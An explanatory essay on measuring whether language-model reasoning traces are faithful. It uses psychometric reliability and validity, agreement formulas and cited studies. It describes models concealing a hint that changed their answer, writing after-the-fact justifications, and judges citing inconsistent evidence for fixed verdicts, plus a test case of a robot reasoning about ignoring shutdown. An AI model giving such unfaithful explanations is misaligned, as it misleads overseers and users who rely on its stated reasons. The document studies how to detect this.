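# Why consistent reasoning traces need not be faithful ones

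## Reasoning traces, faithfulness, reliability and validity

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. People read traces to learn why a model answered as it did. This works only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer, and nobody can tell that by reading it. Some evaluators therefore run the model many times on the same prompt and take agreement between the traces as a good sign. This practice tends to confuse reliability with validity. Psychologists, who have long had to measure things they cannot observe, define reliability as whether a measure gives the same result when repeated and validity as whether it measures what its users think it measures.

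Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model which of two antibiotics, A or B, suits a patient. She runs the prompt 20 times, and the model picks B every time with nearly the same explanation: the patient's kidney results are poor, A is hard on the kidneys, so B is safer. The kidney results may have made the model choose B. But the model might instead choose B because its training data mention B far more often, and then write the kidney argument because recommendations of this kind usually contain one. She would get 20 matching traces in either case, so she can't tell from their consistency whether the kidney results caused the choice.

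She has observed sampling consistency, which is the agreement between outputs drawn repeatedly from one model with the same prompt. It covers both the final answers (answer agreement) and the reasoning text (trace agreement). To judge how much weight to give it, she needs to know how the model produced the 20 texts.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network processes everything so far, the question and its own earlier output, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

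p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The trace comes before the answer, so the network computes the answer from text that includes the trace. As Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a model can therefore record partial results and condition later computation on them, which allows more steps on a harder problem than one pass through the network does. But a model may not use the trace this way, and the choice of B may be settled before the trace begins.

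Temperature controls how much the draws vary. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the decisive point, "B" with a score of 2 and "A" with a score of 1. The formula gives B a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 99.3% at T = 0.2. With the same scores, the chance that 20 independent draws all come out as B therefore rises from about 0.2% at T = 1 to about 87% at T = 0.2. So the pharmacist's perfect record may be due in large part to the temperature setting.

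She may not be able to control the temperature. *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives a range from 0 to 1 with a default of 1. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, temperature no longer has any effect in the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

The AI company Thinking Machines observes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of operations. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company attributes the differences primarily to varying server load, which changes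 the batch size. Suiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, relays the company's test on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, all the same for the first 102 tokens. Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how such rounding differences lead to divergent chains of thought in reasoning models and eventually affect accuracy.

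Random draws and rounding slightly disturb each run but don't change the network's parameters, so a bias towards B that the model learned in training is present in all twenty runs.

### Faithfulness and its three parts

Definitions of faithfulness usually start from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough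 to rate faithfulness would not need the explanation.

Correctness is also separate from faithfulness. If the model misreads a healthy kidney result as a poor one, reasons from the misreading and writes down exactly that reasoning, the trace is faithful but wrong. A trace can also be correct but unfaithful, as when the model chooses B because of a learned tendency and then writes a medically sound argument for it. Jacovi and Goldberg reject judging faithfulness by whether the model's answers are correct, since a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation just as much as a right one. Nwadike and colleagues make the same distinction but call the soundness of the steps "validity", a usage unrelated to the psychometric one.

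Jacovi and Goldberg note that much research assumes a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a method that gives different explanations for near-identical cases is unfaithful. They add that this test is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because a proof would require checking a vast number of cases. If the model had chosen B in all 20 runs but given 20 unrelated reasons, the pharmacist would have had grounds for suspicion, though not conclusive ones, since one different early token can send a model down another route to the same answer. Because the reasons matched, she lacks those grounds, but she still has no proof that the reasons are faithful.

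Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses information. For reasoning traces, "reflects the computation" can also mean several things. Dependence means that changing the trace's content in a relevant way would change the answer. Disclosure means that the trace includes the factors that affected the answer. Correspondence means that the steps in the trace match steps in the model's internal processing.

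A small extension of the antibiotic case shows how they differ. The prompt now ends with a remark that the senior doctor likes B, and the model must also state a dose. Without the remark, the model picks A. With it, the model writes the kidney argument, never mentions the doctor, and picks B. If the pharmacist edits the trace to say that the kidney results are normal and lets the model continue from there, it picks A. The answer therefore depends on the trace, but the trace doesn't disclose that the remark changed the answer. The model also writes that it halves 500 mg to get 250 mg, but inside the network 250 mg is recalled as a familiar figure for that drug, and no halving takes place. That step would lack correspondence even if the model had mentioned the doctor.

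Nwadike and colleagues allow for the first half of this account when they note that a hint the model never mentions may still act through the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters in practice. Young took 10,276 traces from 12 models, all from runs where a planted hint had changed the answer, and had three classifiers decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. A set of text patterns rated 74.4% of the traces faithful. The rate was 82.6% when a panel of language models also examined the traces that the patterns had missed, and 69.7% when a single model judged whether the hint served as a reason or came up only in passing. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first under the panel and seventh under the single judge. Young describes the stricter standard as "epistemic dependence", but measuring dependence requires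 an intervention, such as editing the trace. The judge only read the traces, so all three figures measure disclosure.

### Reliability, validity and systematic error

A bathroom scale is the standard illustration. It reads 3 kg too much, and a person who weighs 70 kg steps on it three times and gets 73.1, 72.9 and 73.0. A statistics textbook page, Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, splits such readings as follows:

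measured value = true value + bias + random error

Averaging many readings shrinks the random error, which is the scatter of a tenth of a kilogram. It doesn't shrink the systematic error of 3 kg, which is in the same direction every time, so the average of a thousand readings would still be 73 kg.

Reliability, in the psychometric sense, is the share of the variance in a score that comes from real differences between the things measured. Adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, so with a scatter of 0.1 kg, nearly all the variance in a clinic's readings is real, and the constant 3 kg error doesn't reduce that share. If the same scale were used to weigh letters, the scatter would be much larger than the differences between them. Reliability therefore depends on both the instrument and the things it measures, and estimating it requires measuring a range of them. The pharmacist's 20 runs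 on one prompt show the scatter but not the real differences between traces.

Sources differ on whether the scale is valid. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Accuracy (i.e., Validity)* treats accuracy and validity as synonyms, which would make the scale invalid. Macmillan calls a biased scale valid because it still measures weight. The dispute matters little in practice, because this kind of error can be corrected. In one of the Office of Research Integrity's examples, researchers discovered that their scale had added 10 pounds to everyone's weight and adjusted for it.

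The textbook's other example is an error that subtraction can't fix. In the nineteenth century the surgeon Paul Broca measured skull volume quite reliably by filling skulls with lead shot and weighing the shot. Skull volume turned out to have no relation to intelligence, which people at the time used it to measure. Trace agreement could fail in the same way. If it mostly reflects how stereotyped a model's phrasing is, no correction will turn it into a measure of faithfulness, however repeatable it is. To find out, an evaluator needs what psychometricians call a criterion, which here is an independent indication of whether a trace is faithful. It would serve the same purpose as the known weight that exposes a faulty scale.

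### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what validity is a property of. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats it as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a test score, so the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. Shepard (2016) reports that the joint *Standards* of the American professional associations in educational research, psychology and educational measurement similarly define validity in terms of a test's proposed uses.

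On this account, trace agreement can be valid only for a particular use. The pharmacist might use it to pick out answers that need a second look, and evidence that unstable answers are more often wrong would support that use. But she might instead use it to certify in the patient's file that the kidney results were the model's reason, which the same evidence would not support.

Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. It may cover too little of the attribute, as when a faithfulness score measures disclosure but not dependence. Or it may reflect something outside the attribute, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. His example is a test of subject knowledge written in needlessly difficult prose. Poor readers lose marks because of the prose, and they would lose them again on a retest. Messick describes this contamination as "excess reliable variance", and because the error repeats,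 it makes the test look more reliable. A model's stock phrases could inflate agreement between its reasoning traces in the same way.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Correlation between the two is not enough. For example, a sound meter's readings of thunder correlate with the brightness of the lightning, because both depend on the same discharge and its distance, but the meter does not measure brightness.

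For the 20 runs, the causal condition requires that agreement would change if the traces became more or less faithful. Agreement can meet this condition even though temperature also changes it, just as a scale can respond to both damp and weight. The existence condition also matters here. If a trace can have one of dependence, disclosure and correspondence without the others as easily as in the antibiotic case, there may be no single attribute called faithfulness for one score to measure.

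The two camps agree more on method than on how to define validity. Messick thinks that direct probes of the processes behind test responses are possibly the most illuminating evidence. Borsboom and colleagues go further, holding that validation research must study how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes. Their causal account gives evaluators of reasoning traces a more precise question, because they can edit a trace and rerun the model, which no psychologist can do with a person's train of thought. Evaluators still need Messick's account to decide how much evidence a given use requires.

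### Validity in AI evaluation

These ideas reached AI mainly through criticism of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. The largest review is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and 29 experts coded these. Of the benchmarks, 18.5% targeted reasoning. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence of validity.

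The last figure is probably too high, because the review counted as evidence, for example, a paper's suggestion that its design captured users' intentions better. The coding was also imperfect. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

Later work makes the same point. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (scores should agree with other measures of the same attribute) and discriminant validity (scores should not agree with measures of different attributes).

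Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people interpret the results as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Inferring that traces are faithful because they agree is a larger leap. Their first recommendation is to define the phenomenon precisely and measure its components separately, which for faithfulness means separate scores for dependence, disclosure and correspondence.

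## Scoring agreement between sampled traces

To score sampling consistency, an evaluator runs one prompt K times with the same model version, temperature and length limit, each time in a fresh conversation. She extracts the final answer from each output, splits the reasoning into steps, and measures how much the outputs agree. Answers and traces need separate scores because a model can produce the same answer with different reasoning.

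Suppose the pharmacist asks about another patient and draws five traces, so K = 5:

| Run | Steps in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kidney results are poor. A is hard on the kidneys. B is safer. | B |
| 2 | Kidney function is reduced. A can damage the kidneys. B is the safer choice. | B |
| 3 | A is hard on the kidneys. The kidney results are poor. B is safer. | B |
| 4 | The patient takes a blood thinner. A interacts with it. B is safer. | B |
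| 5 | The infection is severe. A is stronger. A is the better choice. | A |

In practice, mistakes in extracting answers distort everything that follows. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran seven models on 975 questions and had to correct two such mistakes. Their software had searched for the right answer anywhere in the output, so it could find the answer "D" in the word "drastic". It had also compared whole outputs word for word, so it counted "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" as a disagreement. This pushed consistency to nearly zero for any model that varied its wording. One model kept running out of tokens before it reached an answer, until they raised its limit from 256 to 1,024.

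### Answer agreement

The simplest score is the majority share. If n_a is the number of runs that give answer a, then:

majority share = max_a n_a / K

Four of the five runs chose B, so the share is 0.80. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs of runs that have the same answer:

pairwise agreement = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (K(K − 1))

Five runs make ten pairs, and the four B runs account for six matching ones, which gives 0.60. A third option uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, rescale it so that 1 means full agreement:

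answer consensus = 1 − H / log m, where H = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs with answer a, and m is the number of answer classes, or 2 if there are fewer than two. In the example, H is 0.50 and log 2 is 0.69, so the consensus is 0.28. If the evaluator counted five antibiotics as possible answers instead of two, the consensus for the same runs would be 0.69.

The same five answers score 0.80, 0.60 or 0.28 depending on the formula, so a rule such as "trust anything above 0.75" can't be interpreted unless the evaluator states which formula she used.

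Chance matters too. Two random guesses agree half the time on a two-option question and almost never on an open-ended numerical one, and for this reason Şenol and colleagues warn against comparing consistency across question types. The usual correction is:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)

With a chance level of 0.5, the pharmacist's pairwise agreement of 0.60 shrinks to 0.20.

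### How coarse three samples are

Şenol and colleagues drew three outputs per question at temperature 0.7. With three pairs to compare, pairwise agreement can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. A score of 2/3 is impossible because if two pairs match, all three answers are the same.

Suppose a model picks B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time. The true probability that two runs agree is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Three runs have a 52% chance of scoring 1 and a 48% chance of scoring 1/3. The pharmacist would thus see either perfect or very poor consistency, at nearly even odds, when the model's actual consistency is in between.

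Şenol and colleagues chose three traces to limit costs, and they say that three can reveal substantial instability but not measure it precisely. That seems fair for their purpose. Averaging over hundreds of questions gives a usable figure for a model, though the score for any single question remains imprecise.

If three answers can each only be "yes" or "no", at least two must match, so the score can't fall below 1/3. Yet Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.287 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions. Şenol and colleagues attribute this to the model changing its judgement between runs, but switching between yes and no can't produce a score that low. Presumably the software couldn't extract an answer from some outputs.

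### Trace agreement

Comparing reasoning is harder because two traces can say the same thing in different words. One approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes averaging this similarity over all pairs of outputs. BERTScore compares individual tokens instead. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, averages these similarities for each text, and combines the two averages.

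Şenol and colleagues applied BERTScore to whole traces from seven models. The models scored between 0.823 and 0.930, while their pairwise answer agreement ranged from 0.490 to 0.781. Şenol and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the traces is more stable than the answers. The comparison is weak because they did not rescale BERTScore against a baseline, and two texts about the same question share much of their vocabulary whatever they argue. Shukla and colleagues make a related objection to cosine similarity, which can place contradictory claims close together, such as "the kidney results are poor" and "the kidney results are normal", which differ by one word.

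Shukla and colleagues use entailment instead. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They split each trace into claims and have a language model estimate the probability of entailment in both directions. The distance between two claims is 1 minus the average of the two probabilities. To compare whole traces, they find the cheapest way of lining up the claims without changing their order, charge 1 for each claim left unmatched, and divide by the length of the longer trace. Their conditional reasoning stability is then:

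D = 1 − average distance between traces that give the most common answer

Leaving out run 5 keeps disagreement about the answer from lowering the score for reasoning. For simplicity, this example treats claims in the other four runs as matching either fully or not at all. Runs 1 and 2 are at distance 0. Run 4 shares only its last claim with the others, so its distance from each is 2/3. Run 3 makes the same claims as run 1 but swaps the first two, and because the alignment can't cross over, its distance from run 1 is also 2/3. The average distance over the six pairs is 0.56, and D is 0.44. Runs 3 and 4 are therefore equally far from run 1, even though only run 4 gives different reasons.

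Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, avoid the problem by scoring content and order separately. For content, they pair each step with its best match anywhere in the other trace:

S = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the average best-match similarity for the steps of the first trace, and R is the same average for the second. With all-or-nothing matching, runs 1 and 3 score 1, while runs 1 and 4 score 1/3. The order score is a version of Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of step pairs in the same order in both traces minus the fraction in reversed order. Runs 1 and 3 have two pairs in the same order and one reversed, which gives 1/3. Sun and colleagues adapt the calculation to allow partial matches.

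The step similarities come from embeddings, so contradictory steps may still be scored as matches. For readability, the similarities are rescaled so that 0 is the average for sentences from unrelated questions and 1 is close to the similarity between a sentence and its translation.

Entailment tests also make mistakes. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". The shorter one does not entail the longer, so a strict two-way test treats them as different in meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a human's. On three indices where 1 is a perfect match, both entailment and embedding methods scored between about 0.6 and 0.9, and neither was clearly better. An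 evaluator who uses either should read a sample of the pairs herself.

### What these scores are for

Researchers developed most of these methods to get more correct answers or to catch wrong ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample many reasoning paths and take the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples agreeing with the winning answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

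Wang and colleagues' method assumes that different correct traces tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers, so it doesn't need the traces themselves to agree. It worked less well with a search procedure that produced less varied traces. Treating high agreement between traces as a good sign therefore relies on a different principle from the one they tested. They also found that a trace could reach the right answer through false statements. In one example, the model correctly denied that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US Albany, but cited slightly wrong population figures.

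Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it in three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. A simple version, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes, uses the share of samples in each group and needs no access to the model's probabilities:

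semantic entropy = −Σ_k p(C_k) log p(C_k)

Here p(C_k) is the share of samples in group k. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and tested whether high semantic entropy predicted wrong answers. The AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Entropy computed over exact wording scored only 0.691.

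Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, such as when a model names the target of a cancer drug correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. They say that it does not help when outputs are systematically wrong, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception. The method would therefore miss a learned bias towards antibiotic B.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks longer texts sentence by sentence. Its test used 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, and 20 further versions of each, sampled at temperature 1. The best-performing variant uses a language model to check whether each version supports a given sentence, scores the answer 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, and averages these into an inconsistency score for the sentence. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences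 in the original passages for accuracy and found errors in 73%. On a scale where random ranking would score 72.96 and perfect detection 100, this variant scored 93.42. A variant based on entailment and contradiction scored 92.50 and one based on BERTScore 81.96, which is some reason to prefer entailment to BERTScore when the budget allows.

All three methods were useful when judged by correctness, the criterion their developers chose, but none was designed to detect unfaithful reasoning. Even the score that Shukla and colleagues propose, which has "faithfulness" in its name, measures agreement within and between texts, not the model's internal computation. Conditional stability is one of the score's four components. Their study is so far a preregistered plan without results.

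### Matching answers with different reasons

Sampled traces can agree almost perfectly on the answer while their stated reasons vary widely. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied language models acting as judges. Four models each wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees, 320 texts in all. The same four models then judged every text against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed under a word limit, and justified each verdict. Each judge evaluated each text 90 times at temperature 0.

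Average agreement on the verdicts was between 99.30% and 99.99%, depending on the application and the type of question. To score the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the main number, quotation or assertion from each one, grouped near-identical extracts using embeddings, and measured the share of runs in the largest group. This share was 99.2% when the task was to find a specific phrase, but only 19.4% when it was to check that a review had no more than 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another and return "yes" both times.

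Those two counts can't both be right, so at least one justification is false. But either count would support the verdict, and the study didn't test whether the judges used the counts to reach it. Shergadwala suggests that the judges invented evidence for a verdict they had already settled on, which is plausible but unproven. Some low scores are also less alarming than they look. On whether a career statement was action-oriented, the largest group held 35% of runs, partly because judges cited different words from the text, such as "transform" and "lead", which can both be good evidence.

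The study also shows two ways the scores can mislead. First, the largest group's share depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word check, it was 33.4% with five runs and 19.4% with all 90. With five runs it can't be less than 20%, since the largest group contains at least one run. Second, correcting for chance can make agreement look low when it is high. On one question the judges agreed 99.80% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a common chance-corrected score, was only 0.523. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each verdict occurs. When nearly every verdict is the same, that estimate is close to 1, and a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.996.

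Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and reasons when they asked six models the same questions in seven languages. They used 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and compared two traces only when both reached the correct answer. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the average cosine similarity of whole outputs ranged from 0.770 to 0.857. Structural similarity was only 0.502 to 0.629, and the order score was 0.307 to 0.470.

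These scales aren't directly comparable, so the rankings are better evidence. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-output similarity, between 52% and 67% were outside the top quarter for structural similarity. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be 75%. Bilingual readers also rated how far the reasoning matched in 120 pairs of traces, half English–Chinese and half English–Spanish. Their ratings correlated with structural similarity (0.37 and 0.44) but hardly at all with whole-output similarity (−0.07 and 0.03). The samples are small and come from one model, but they are good reason not to rely on a single cosine score for an entire trace.

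Changing the language explains part of the divergence. In a control with 337 questions, two English traces for differently worded versions of a question were on average 0.09 more similar than traces in different languages. Even within English, whole-output similarity missed many differences. Sun and colleagues did not resample an identical prompt, so their figures don't measure sampling consistency.

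### Agreement between a trace and its own answer

"Consistency" can also mean that a single trace supports the answer that follows it. A model could argue for antibiotic A but answer B in all 20 runs. The traces would agree perfectly with each other, as would the answers, even though no trace supported its answer. The model could also argue for and choose A in half the runs, and B in the rest. Every trace would then support its answer, but agreement between runs would be poor.

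Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a tool that checks this fit in existing records of safety evaluations. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each trace and answer and looks for six kinds of mismatch:

- The text doesn't engage with the question.
- The reasoning contradicts itself.
- The reasoning is too confused to reach a conclusion.
- The answer reverses the conclusion.
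- The answer ignores considerations that the reasoning raised.
- The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer.

In one test case, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown command and then answers that it must shut down now.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, many of which she had edited to introduce a mismatch. It was right in 96% of the cases it flagged and caught 71% of the mismatches, but it correctly labelled none of the five examples of self-contradictory reasoning. On other safety evaluations with three models, it flagged between 0% and 26% of transcripts. The highest rate came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text belonged to. Most of those flags were for reasoning that looked too thin, and some may have occurred because Gemini supplies only a summary of its reasoning.

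The scanner needs no repeated runs or edited prompts, so it is practical for old transcripts. A mismatch is a reason to distrust a trace as an explanation, but a match is much weaker evidence for trusting it. Santano notes that a model may have produced the whole argument after the fact.

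## Estimating the reliability of a trace score

A trace score that barely changes between samples for the same question can still be unreliable if average scores differ even less between questions. Suppose the pharmacist's hospital turns 200 patient cases into questions and draws several traces for each. A language model rates how well each trace supports its answer, from 0 to 1. The pharmacist wants to use these scores to find the cases where the traces support their answers poorly.

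### Reliability as a ratio of variances

Classical test theory, the source of most reliability formulas, treats each rating as a stable value plus random error:

X_qk = μ + b_q + e_qk

X_qk is the rating of trace k on question q, and μ is the overall average. The term b_q is how far the question's long-run average lies from μ, and e_qk is how far this particular trace lies from the question's average. Call the variance of b between questions σ_b² and the variance of e within a question σ_w². If the errors are independent of each other and of b, the variances add up, and:

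reliability of one sample = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Psychologists call this ratio an intraclass correlation, or ICC. It equals the correlation the pharmacist would expect between two columns of ratings, each column covering one trace per question. The columns share only b_q, so their covariance is σ_b², and each has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w².

Averaging K traces per question leaves b_q alone and divides the error variance by K:

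R_K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)

Writing R_1 for the reliability of one sample turns this into the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

R_K = K·R_1 / (1 + (K − 1)·R_1)

Here are two invented scores:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Variance within a question | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Reliability of one sample | 0.50 | 0.20 |
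| Reliability of the mean of 8 samples | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Samples needed for a reliability of 0.80 | 4 | 16 |

Score B is worse than Score A at telling questions apart, because it varies 80 times less between questions but only 20 times less between samples of the same question. Anyone looking only at repeated runs of one question would prefer Score B, because those runs don't show how much the scores vary between questions.

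In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on scientific tasks, five times in each of several hundred configurations. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and variation between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. With R_1 = 0.461, the formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for five runs, which fits their advice to use about five.

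To estimate σ_b², an evaluator takes the variance of the question averages and subtracts σ_w²/K, because an average of K traces still contains some noise. Without the subtraction, five traces per question would give an estimate of 0.31 for Score B's single-sample reliability instead of 0.20. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) omit the subtraction in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question, so the omission makes little difference for those, but it would matter more for the one they ran only eight times.

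Their results also show how easily people mistake a high ICC for low variability. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time, with an ICC of 0.304. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with an ICC of 0.629, and Mustahsan and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-5 was more consistent. But right-or-wrong scores have a total variance of p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and multiplying this by 1 − ICC gives a within-question variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's results varied roughly twice as much between runs of the same question, and its ICC was higher only because its success rate differed far more from question to question.

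### What counts as error, and on which questions

The ratio treats all variation between traces of one question as error. This is appropriate for a claim about how the model usually reasons on that question, but not for a claim about one particular trace, because some traces may be faithful and others not, in which case part of the variation is real. To estimate the error in a single trace's rating, the pharmacist would have to rate that trace several times and compare the spread of those ratings with the differences between traces.

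The choice of questions affects a reliability estimate as much. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. Zhu then computed KR-20, a reliability coefficient that treats the checklist items as repeated measurements. It was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a marker who made no mistakes would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality.

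A reliability figure from a mixed set of patients may be far too high for a ward where every patient has kidney disease. An evaluator should report both variances and describe the questions, so that readers can judge whether the ratio applies to their own cases.

### The reliability paradox

Psychologists had the same problem with some of their best-established experiments. In the flanker task, people indicate which way a central arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Opposing arrows slow people down, and the effect is easy to replicate. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave this and other tasks to students twice, three weeks apart.

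In their first group, the slowing had a typical measurement error of only 15 milliseconds, compared with 24 and 32 for the two response times used to calculate it. Yet its reliability was 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 0.66 for the response times. Subtracting one time from the other removes much of the difference between generally fast and generally slow people, so less variation remains to distinguish them. The figures imply that people differed by roughly 12 milliseconds in the slowing but by 40 in their response times with matching arrows. The slowing was more reliable in a second group, at 0.57. In another task, people robustly responded faster to a large letter than to the small letters composing it, but this difference had an estimated reliability of 0.

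"Reliable" means almost opposite things to experimenters and to researchers who rank people. Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters want everyone to show much the same effect, because this makes an average easy to reproduce, while researchers who rank people need them to differ.

Both meanings of reliability apply to trace scores. With 200 questions and eight traces each, the standard error of the overall average would be about 0.002 for Score B and 0.015 for Score A. Score B is much better for estimating a model's average trace rating, while Score A is better for finding questions with unusual traces. Scores that subtract a trace's rating without a hint from its rating with one are particularly suspect, because they may lose between-question variance just as the flanker score does. Low reliability is also a problem when comparing groups of questions. *Clarifying the reliability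 paradox* points out that it weakens group differences too, contrary to some earlier studies.

### When agreement itself is the score

So far, each trace has had its own rating, and repeated samples have served to estimate its error. An evaluator can also score a question by how well its repeated samples agree, using any of the formulas for comparing answers or steps. Five traces then produce one score, and she can't use the spread among them as its error because the score already measures that spread.

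The two uses rest on conflicting assumptions. A single σ_w² describes every question well only if traces vary about equally on all of them, whereas an agreement score is useful only if traces vary more on some questions than on others. *Putting the individual into reliability* raises the same issue for people, because one pooled reliability figure can misdescribe many of them if some are more erratic than others.

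To find the reliability of an agreement score, she can draw two independent batches of traces for every question, compute agreement in each batch, and correlate the two sets of scores. Suppose the model picks antibiotic B 80% of the time on half the questions and 95% of the time on the rest, and otherwise picks A. The true chance that two runs agree is 0.68 on the less stable questions and 0.905 on the more stable ones. That is a sizeable difference, but five runs measure it poorly. The variance between questions is 0.0127, while the average sampling variance of pairwise agreement is 0.0440, which gives:

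0.0127 / (0.0127 + 0.0440) = 0.22

Agreement scores from two batches of five runs would correlate at about 0.22. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.37 for the average of the two scores. A single agreement score from all ten runs is slightly more reliable, at 0.38, because it also compares runs across the batches. Reaching 0.80 would take about 60 runs per question. After only five runs, differences between questions labeled "stable" and "unstable" are mostly due to chance.

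The batches must not overlap. *Exploring the relationship between mean performance and within-person variability* describes smartphone tests in which researchers scored each adult by how much their results varied. For most measures, variability over the first four sessions correlated above 0.76 with variability over all five. That comparison is reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was to find out whether they could use four sessions instead of five. But it would be too high as an estimate of reliability, since both scores include the same four sessions.

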